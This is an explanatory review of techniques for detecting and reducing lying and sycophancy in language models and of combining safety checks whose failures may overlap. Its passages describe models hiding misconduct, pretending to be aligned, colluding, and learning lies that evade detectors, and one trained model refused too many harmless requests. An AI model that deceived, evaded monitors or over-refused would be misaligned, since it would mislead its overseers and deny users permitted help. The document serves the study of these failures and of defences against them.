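Asking a model whether it lied also works better with more capable models. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B recognised its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, while Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. Asking whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied worked better than asking "Did you lie?", perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

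### Training a model to confess

In 2025, OpenAI tested a method called "confessions", in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting misconduct doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide what it did. In tests, GPT-5 Thinking often admitted misconduct that its answer had left out, and training made the reports modestly more honest.

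Anthropic's examples in which a model admits that it gave bad advice earlier are similar, though the model learns from them by copying written confessions. Used alone, these examples improved lie detection more than the examples about deceptive instructions did, but they did less to make the models honest.

A model's confession can cover only what the model has information about. Hopkins and colleagues gave models example questions with a star beside each correct answer, then a question with a star beside a wrong answer. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. The models may have been hiding the real reason, or the process that wrote the explanation may have had no information about it. If that information was missing, rewarding honest reports can't help much.

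### Persona vectors

A persona vector, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, is a direction in a model's activations for a character trait such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure for finding one is automated and needs only a description of the trait. The procedure generates responses with and without the trait, then takes the difference between the average activations of the two sets, the same difference in means that gives a truth direction.

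Developers can monitor a model's score along the vector, or subtract the vector while the model runs. They can also add it during training and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Suppose training on a set of flattering answers would raise a model's sycophancy score from 1 to 3. If the added vector supplies the extra 2, training should change the parameters less, and the score should return to about 1 once developers remove the vector.

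In practice, preventative steering works only partly. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic or made-up answers. Without steering, the trained models scored 89 to 100% on these traits. With the strongest preventative steering, they still scored 28 to 76% for sycophancy and 70 to 95% for making things up. Subtracting the vector from the original models lowered the scores below 6%, but those models had not been trained on the bad answers, so the results aren't comparable. In one case, the subtraction also made many answers incoherent.

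Preventative steering had a larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to change. Steering against made-up answers lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% on the Llama model, and from 72% and 91% to about 5% on the two Qwen models. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have counteracted the training data, which seemed to weaken refusals. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate on Llama from 8% to 12%. General-knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who tested only capability would have missed these effects. Each result comes from one training run.

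Wang and colleagues also tried preventative steering for honesty. They pushed a model towards dishonesty while training it on honest answers, so that it would have to compensate, but this worked no better than prompting.

A vector made for another purpose can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge reduced it 68% as much as a purpose-made vector on a Gemma model and 98% as much on a Qwen model. The vectors' strength still needed tuning for each task, and the check for new factual errors covered only 16 facts.

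### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn a bad behaviour from training data along with a good one. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was left out.

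The instruction makes the model assign a higher probability to the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The loss, −log p, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so training with the instruction pushes the model far less towards speaking Spanish in general. Preventative steering relies on a similar idea, but inoculation needs no access to activations.

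Tan and colleagues also tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned the narrow fault. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention a fault didn't have this effect, which supports their explanation.

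However, inoculation may only hide the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that gives it Hitler's biography and personality, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction at test time, most of the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Adding the instruction back to the prompt raised the rate to almost 100%. For some models, the rate reached 90% with the harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger the Hitler persona.

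In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the original instruction led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 21.6% of cases. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate fell to 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any misaligned answers. The difference matters because Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model probably learns from its own answers. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't help much.

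Training on good examples can leave a similar problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and honest answers. The model then behaved well on standard questions. When the prompt asked for a coding format, it misbehaved about ten times as often, though still in only 0.4% of answers. Developers who use honesty training should therefore also test prompts that resemble whatever taught the model to lie.

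Activations may help find such prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Activation similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did. Using an invented word in the inoculation instruction doesn't remove the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still triggered bad behaviour.

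### Self-other overlap

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, tried to reduce deception by making a model process situations involving other people more like situations involving itself. The idea, described in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024), comes from research on empathy, which suggests that people's brain activity is partly the same for their own experiences and for other people's.

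In the main test, a model and a burglar named Bob both want to steal the same valuable object. Bob asks which room it is in, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the wrong one. The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the model is recommending a room to itself or to Bob. It reduces the difference between their activations at one layer:

loss = average of (a_self − a_Bob)²

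where the average is over all the entries of the activation. Deception fell from 74% to 17% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9% in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, and from 100% to 3% in CalmeRys, which has 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. Training all three models five times took about 65 minutes on one graphics processor. Scores for general ability fell slightly in the two larger models, and all three could still mostly tell what Bob believed from what they knew themselves.

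The test doesn't show whether the models became more honest in general. A model would recommend the room with the valuable object to itself, so making the two cases similar could just teach it to name that room. In a different game about finding treasure, deception disappeared in the two larger models but stayed at almost 100% in Mistral. All of these scenarios involve misleading Bob about where something is. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that the training needs a wider range of situations. Wang and colleagues didn't include this technique in their comparison.

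### The techniques side by side

| Technique | Access needed | Cost | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | Answers, and the ability to replay a conversation | 48 short questions per check | AUROC above 0.99 on new topics with GPT-3.5 | AUROC of 0.42 on sycophantic lies |
| Asking a model whether a quoted answer is false | Answers only | One extra question | AUROC of 0.82 across five settings, or 0.88 after honesty training | Unreliable on weaker models |
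| Honesty prompts | Control of the prompt | Almost nothing | Raised honesty from 52% to 65% when added to honesty training | Almost no effect in the burglar test |
| Honesty training | Ability to train the model | About 10,000 sets of model-written instructions and a light training run | Raised honesty from 27% to 52% | Only 36% honesty about a hidden goal |
| Confessions | Ability to train the model | Extra training and a report after each answer | GPT-5 Thinking often admitted hidden misconduct | Can't report what the model doesn't recognise |
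| Persona vectors | Activations, and training for the preventative version | Model-written examples and a difference between averages | Subtraction lowered trait scores below 6% in models without the bad training | Preventative steering works only partly and can change refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | Control of the training prompts | One added instruction | Greatly reduced emergent misalignment in standard tests | Related or even opposite prompts can bring the behaviour back |
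| Self-other overlap | Activations and ability to train the model | About an hour on one graphics processor for three models | Deception fell from 100% to 3% in the largest model | Almost no effect on Mistral-7B in the treasure game |

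## Do cheap techniques protect better in combination?

Every technique in the table above fails in some known situation. Combining several should help if one works where another fails. If they all fail on the same cases, adding more of them mostly adds work without much more protection.

### Hodge-podge alignment

In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, Cleo Nardo (2022) asked what the field could do with more than 6,000 full-time researchers and software developers. Nardo thought most alignment researchers expected a single method to solve the problem, and supported many lines of research only because nobody knew which one would find it. Nardo explored the possibility that safety instead requires applying every half-finished method to the same system at once.

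The plan starts with a catalogue of methods, modelled on the standard building blocks of cryptography. Each entry has a type signature (the kinds of object the method takes in and produces), documentation (how the method should behave) and an implementation (code meant to behave that way). Researchers would connect methods with matching inputs and outputs to form "assemblages", then study these with theory and experiments. If a method didn't behave as documented, they could replace it with another that has the same signature.

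Nardo's example combines four ideas. An AI system scores its possible actions by how well they serve human values, as far as developers can specify those values, and subtracts a penalty for actions that change the world a lot. It then picks at random from the top-scoring 1%, because the highest-scoring action may be there only because of a mistake in the scoring. With a million possible actions, the highest-scoring one has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being picked. The system can communicate only through a kilobyte of text, and people inspect a simplified version of its neural network throughout training and use.

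Cheap techniques fit the same scheme. A truth probe turns an activation into a score, activation steering turns one activation into another, and honesty training turns one model into another. But matching types show only that two methods can be connected. A probe can run on a retrained model's activations, which are lists of the same length, even if retraining has moved the direction that the probe reads. In the discussion of *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, one reader doubted that types could express safety at all, since a type checker can confirm that a function returns a whole number but not that the number is below 9,000. Others replied that some programming languages can enforce such limits. However, honesty is much harder to define than a numerical limit.

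Nardo would call an assemblage of methods reliable only if a sound argument shows that the whole will do what it is meant to do if each part does, experiments support that argument, and every smaller assemblage inside it is also reliable. Ten methods would require testing 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before considering the order in which to apply them.

Nardo still saw several reasons to combine methods. If one of twenty methods works and nobody knows which, applying all twenty ensures that developers use it. If all twenty are unreliable, one may still stop a failure that the others miss. Methods that don't work alone might work together, though Nardo was less confident of this. But a system would probably become less capable as developers add methods, so they would have to balance protection against capability, much as operators of a nuclear reactor insert and withdraw control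 rods.

### Bumpers

A later proposal, Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* (Anthropic, 2025), relies on layers mainly to detect failures. Bowman compares training the first very capable general AI systems to a child's first game of bowling, where bumpers along the gutters keep poorly aimed balls on the lane. Developers who can't be sure of training an aligned model could still make it a top priority to build safeguards that let them notice a misaligned one and correct course.

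A summary of *Putting up Bumpers* describes a process in which developers train a model and audit it with several independent methods. If a warning sign appears, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again.

Retraining after a failed audit works better if developers first fix what caused the misalignment. Otherwise, it mostly gives misaligned models more chances to pass. Suppose 90 of every 100 training runs produce a misaligned model, and the audits miss 10% of misaligned models but never flag an aligned one. Nine misaligned models and ten aligned ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 47% chance of being misaligned. If developers fix the cause and only ten runs in 100 produce a misaligned model, one misaligned model and 90 aligned ones will pass, and the chance drops to about 1%.

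### The arithmetic of shared failures

Better audits would also help, and combining several checks is one way to get them. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad cases, and people investigate if any of them raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad cases.

Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three checks. Each check still misses 10% in total, so it misses 5/95 = 5.3% of the remaining cases. If those misses are independent, the share that gets past all n checks is

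joint miss rate = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

where c is the share of cases that defeats every check and q is each check's miss rate on the rest. For three checks this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%, about fifty times the independent figure.

A fourth check of the same kind lowers the rate only from 5.01% to 5.00%. A much worse check, which misses 30% of cases but independently of the others, lowers it to 1.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to research funding, arguing that developers should often prefer a less reliable technique to a more reliable one whose failures overlap with those of existing techniques.

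The rule for combining checks matters too. Suppose two independent checks each miss 10% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. If either can raise the alarm, together they miss 1% of lies and flag about 2% of honest answers. If both must agree, as in two-stage screening, they miss 19% of lies and flag 0.01% of honest answers. Two-stage screening therefore saves compute and prevents false alarms, but it doesn't provide the layered protection that Nardo had in mind. Letting any check raise the alarm does provide that protection, but if the checks miss the same lies and wrongly flag different honest answers, the false alarms add up while few additional lies are caught.

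### Do the same cases defeat every method?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Nardo that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases for roughly the same reasons. In the formula's terms, he expected c to be large. He cited a well-known list of reasons alignment is difficult, including core problems that he said most strategies don't handle.

Results on lie detectors give this objection some support. The unrelated-questions detector uses only a model's answers and truth probes use only its activations, yet both failed on sycophantic answers. The tests used different models and data, so they don't show that both methods would miss the same individual answers.

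Charlie Steiner raised a different objection. Layered protection usually guards a working system, such as an aeroplane, against accidents, but preventing every accident doesn't make a misaligned AI system friendly. Steiner compared the plan to designing a fusion reactor by combining features from twenty designs that don't work. One reader replied that this applies to methods for giving a system good goals, but that many other methods, such as restricting its communication, are meant to limit the damage from a system with bad goals. Lie detectors belong to the second group, so Steiner's objection has less force against them than Wentworth's does.

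Dung and Mai tried to work out which failures different techniques share. They took seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged each combination from the literature. These are their judgements for five of the techniques:

| Condition | Training on human ratings | Training on AI ratings, or on a weaker supervisor's labels | Debate | Representation engineering |
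|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or lost performance | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unclear | Unaffected |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | May fail | May fail | Unaffected | May fail |
| AI systems collude with each other | Unaffected | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
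| Training on a narrow fault causes wider misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Dung and Mai consider it very risky to rely only on the training methods that developers already use, because those methods share almost all their weaknesses. They see promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, which includes the honesty directions that Zou and colleagues used for steering. In their view, debate might expose a model that pretends to be aligned, and representation engineering has few of debate's other weaknesses. Both may fail if alignment training generalises badly. The other two techniques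 in the study have fewer weaknesses but would be much more expensive or reduce performance much more.

Dung and Mai stress that their judgements are theoretical, and some look optimistic. For example, they expect representation engineering to keep working at any level of capability because it detects the circuits behind a behaviour. But a direction often only correlates with a behaviour, and honesty steering did less than honesty training in Anthropic's comparison. We also can't get a value for c from the table, because two techniques may both be weak against models that pretend to be aligned and still catch different models.

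### When one method undoes another

One reader replied to Wentworth that a well-constructed assemblage of methods should have all the safety guarantees of its parts. On this view, adding any method that works makes the whole assemblage work, so a combination can't do worse than its best method. The reader didn't define "well-constructed", and most of the difficulty is in working out what it requires.

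The argument holds for checks that only read a model's text or activations. If any one check can raise the alarm, adding another can't make the group miss more lies, though it can cause more false alarms. The argument doesn't hold for methods that change the model. The discussion of *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* includes a possible counterexample. Tools that let people inspect and edit an AI system's internal state might make the system less safe if it could use them on itself.

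Wang and colleagues observed a simpler counterexample in their comparison. Steering made models somewhat more honest but ruined the lie detector that works by asking a model whether a quoted answer is false.

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied such interactions more systematically in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*. They tested 417 combinations of methods that edit facts in a model, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or compress it to run on less hardware. None of these methods targets honesty, but the study shows how to test whether one change to a model survives another.

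They applied each pair of methods in both orders. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores, between 0 and 1, that one of the methods gets on its own test in the two orders. Then

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂) and order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|

The first measures how much a pair of techniques loses even when applied in the better order, and the second measures how much the order matters. In one experiment, Kolbeinsson and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B new answers to factual questions, in batches of 50, and made it forget hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The table shows how well the model retained the new answers, with the score for the better order first. The scores are calculated from the two reported measures.

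| Method for removing knowledge | Edits by ordinary fine-tuning | Edits by MEMIT | Edits by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.53 | 1.00 / 0.44 |
| RMU | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less probable but often damages other knowledge. When it was combined with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, every edit survived in one order, presumably when the edits came last, and none survived in the other. Gradient difference also trains the model to keep its predictions on unrelated text. This helped, but the result still depended on the order. RMU disturbs the model's activations only on text about the unwanted topic, and it hardly affected the edits in either order.

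The best order depended on the technique. Editing generally worked better after pruning, a kind of compression that sets many parameters to zero, while removing knowledge generally worked better before it. Ordinary ability tests didn't reveal these differences. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined MEMIT with one pruning method, the edits scored 0.95 in one order and 0.71 in the other, but the order made no difference to general knowledge. Developers compress most models before release, so they should test a probe or steering vector again on the compressed version.

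### Steering several traits at once

Adding two steering directions to the same activation can also cause interference:

r′ = r + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

If both directions have length 1 and c is now their cosine similarity, the score along v₁ changes by α₁ + α₂c. Suppose one direction makes a model more honest, the other makes it more agreeable, and their cosine similarity is −0.5. Adding both with a strength of 2 raises each score by only 2 − 1 = 1. Raising each score by 2 requires a strength of 4 for both directions, which moves the activation twice as far from its normal value, making side effects more likely.

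Perpendicular directions avoid this problem in the scores, but they can still interact in later layers, which don't simply add their effects. Steering along even one direction can have unintended effects. For instance, preventative steering against sycophancy made a Llama model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anyone who steers several traits therefore needs to measure the combined effect on behaviour, including on traits they didn't mean to change.

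### Automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a much larger search for useful combinations. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, shared their results, and trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour per attempt. They couldn't use text from stronger models as training data.

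Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. A method's overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of each gap it closed, which favors balanced improvement. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps gets ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

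Many of the 1,601 proposed methods combined techniques. About 63% added something to preserve general ability, such as a penalty for moving far from the original model, and 24% used activation steering. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited what the agents could use, which gives an idea of how much each part contributed:

| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
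| Training on example answers, with the agents free to construct data | 4.5% |
| Training on example answers from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Example answers plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a copy of itself, for example one that hasn't seen the user's opinion. The winning method first steered the copy away from sycophancy, then trained the model to match it. Steering and self-distillation worked well together here, with steering supplying a better target for training. Each row comes from one run, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't check these differences on benchmarks the agents hadn't optimised.

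Chen and colleagues checked their main results. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits, where a Claude model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every test, though the improvement was sometimes modest. For example, the model trained against deception improved from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst.

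Testing on several benchmarks was essential. When the agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model processes), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap and −12%, meaning it made the model worse on the latter. The ability checks were also fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them, but the tests were too small to rule out chance.

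Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help them.

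The agents' methods lacked variety, which is a drawback for anyone who wants techniques with different weaknesses. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On a problem involving jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), five agents started from five different human ideas. This made their early attempts more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. A search that rewards only the best score will tend to produce many versions of one method, and those versions will probably share its failures.

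The study also tested whether fixing one problem worsens another. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. All ten improved in 116 of 340 trained versions of the smaller model and 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. The main conflict was with helpfulness. The best acceptable version of the smaller model closed 23% of the gap on deception and 17% on sycophancy. Another version closed 49% and 65%, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests.

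In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agents had optimised for this kind of audit, and Claude models did the auditing and judging. The researcher, auditor and judge could therefore all miss a problem that Claude models don't recognise, which is the risk of shared failure shown in the arithmetic.

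### Which cheap methods might fail differently?

Two methods are more likely to fail on different cases if they use different information and are trained on different examples. Logistic regression and difference in means, fitted to the same activations, meet neither condition. Neither do CCS and the principal-component method, which tend to find the same prominent feature. Combining many such probes improved results on some tasks but didn't make them reliable. Even methods as different as asking a model to check its own answer and using a truth probe both depend on what that model has learned, so both could miss a falsehood it has learned as true.

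These pairs look more promising:

| Pair | Why they might miss different cases | What might defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that reads written reasoning, and a deception probe | The monitor needs the plan to appear in the text, while the probe needs activations similar to those in its training examples | A new kind of lie that the model doesn't write about |
| A truth probe and a deception probe | The first could catch a false statement, and the second a misleading true one | Sycophantic answers, on which both kinds have failed |
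| A truth probe and a search of outside documents | The documents don't depend on what the model represents | A widespread mistake, or a question that no document answers |
| Honesty training, and a probe that developers never train against | Training reduces the number of lies, and the probe looks for those that remain | Training that also changes the activations the probe reads |

The first pair, the probe and the monitor, has the best evidence. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, the probe did better on models that don't write out their reasoning, and the monitor did better on models that do. To show how well the two work together, researchers would still need to set a shared false-alarm limit and count the cases that both miss.

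### Measuring shared failures

To get those counts, researchers would first set the cut-offs so that both detectors raise false alarms equally often. They would then run both on the same labelled lies, including kinds that neither detector's developers had used, and count how many lies both catch, only one catches, and neither catches.

Suppose the first detector misses 200 of 1,000 lies and the second misses 300. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60. If they instead both miss 180, the second detector catches only 20 of the 200 lies the first missed. Using both would lower the miss rate only from 20% to 18%, which would hardly justify the second detector's additional false alarms.

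Researchers should also report the counts separately for each kind of lie. Suppose half the lies are easy and both detectors catch them all, while each detector independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each then misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent across the whole set, 4% of lies would get past both. The actual figure is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%. The extra misses come from the mix of easy and hard lies, which is a mild form of Wentworth's objection.

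Showing that two detectors rarely miss the same lie takes a lot of data. If at least one of them catches each of 1,000 test lies, the true joint miss rate (the share of lies that both miss) could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 lies with no joint miss, and the result would apply only to lies like those in the test.

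None of this shows what happens when a model changes in response to the detectors. Researchers could test that by rewarding a model for lies that get past one detector, without using the other in training. If the second detector's miss rate also rises, the two share a weakness that training can exploit, even if their misses looked independent before training.
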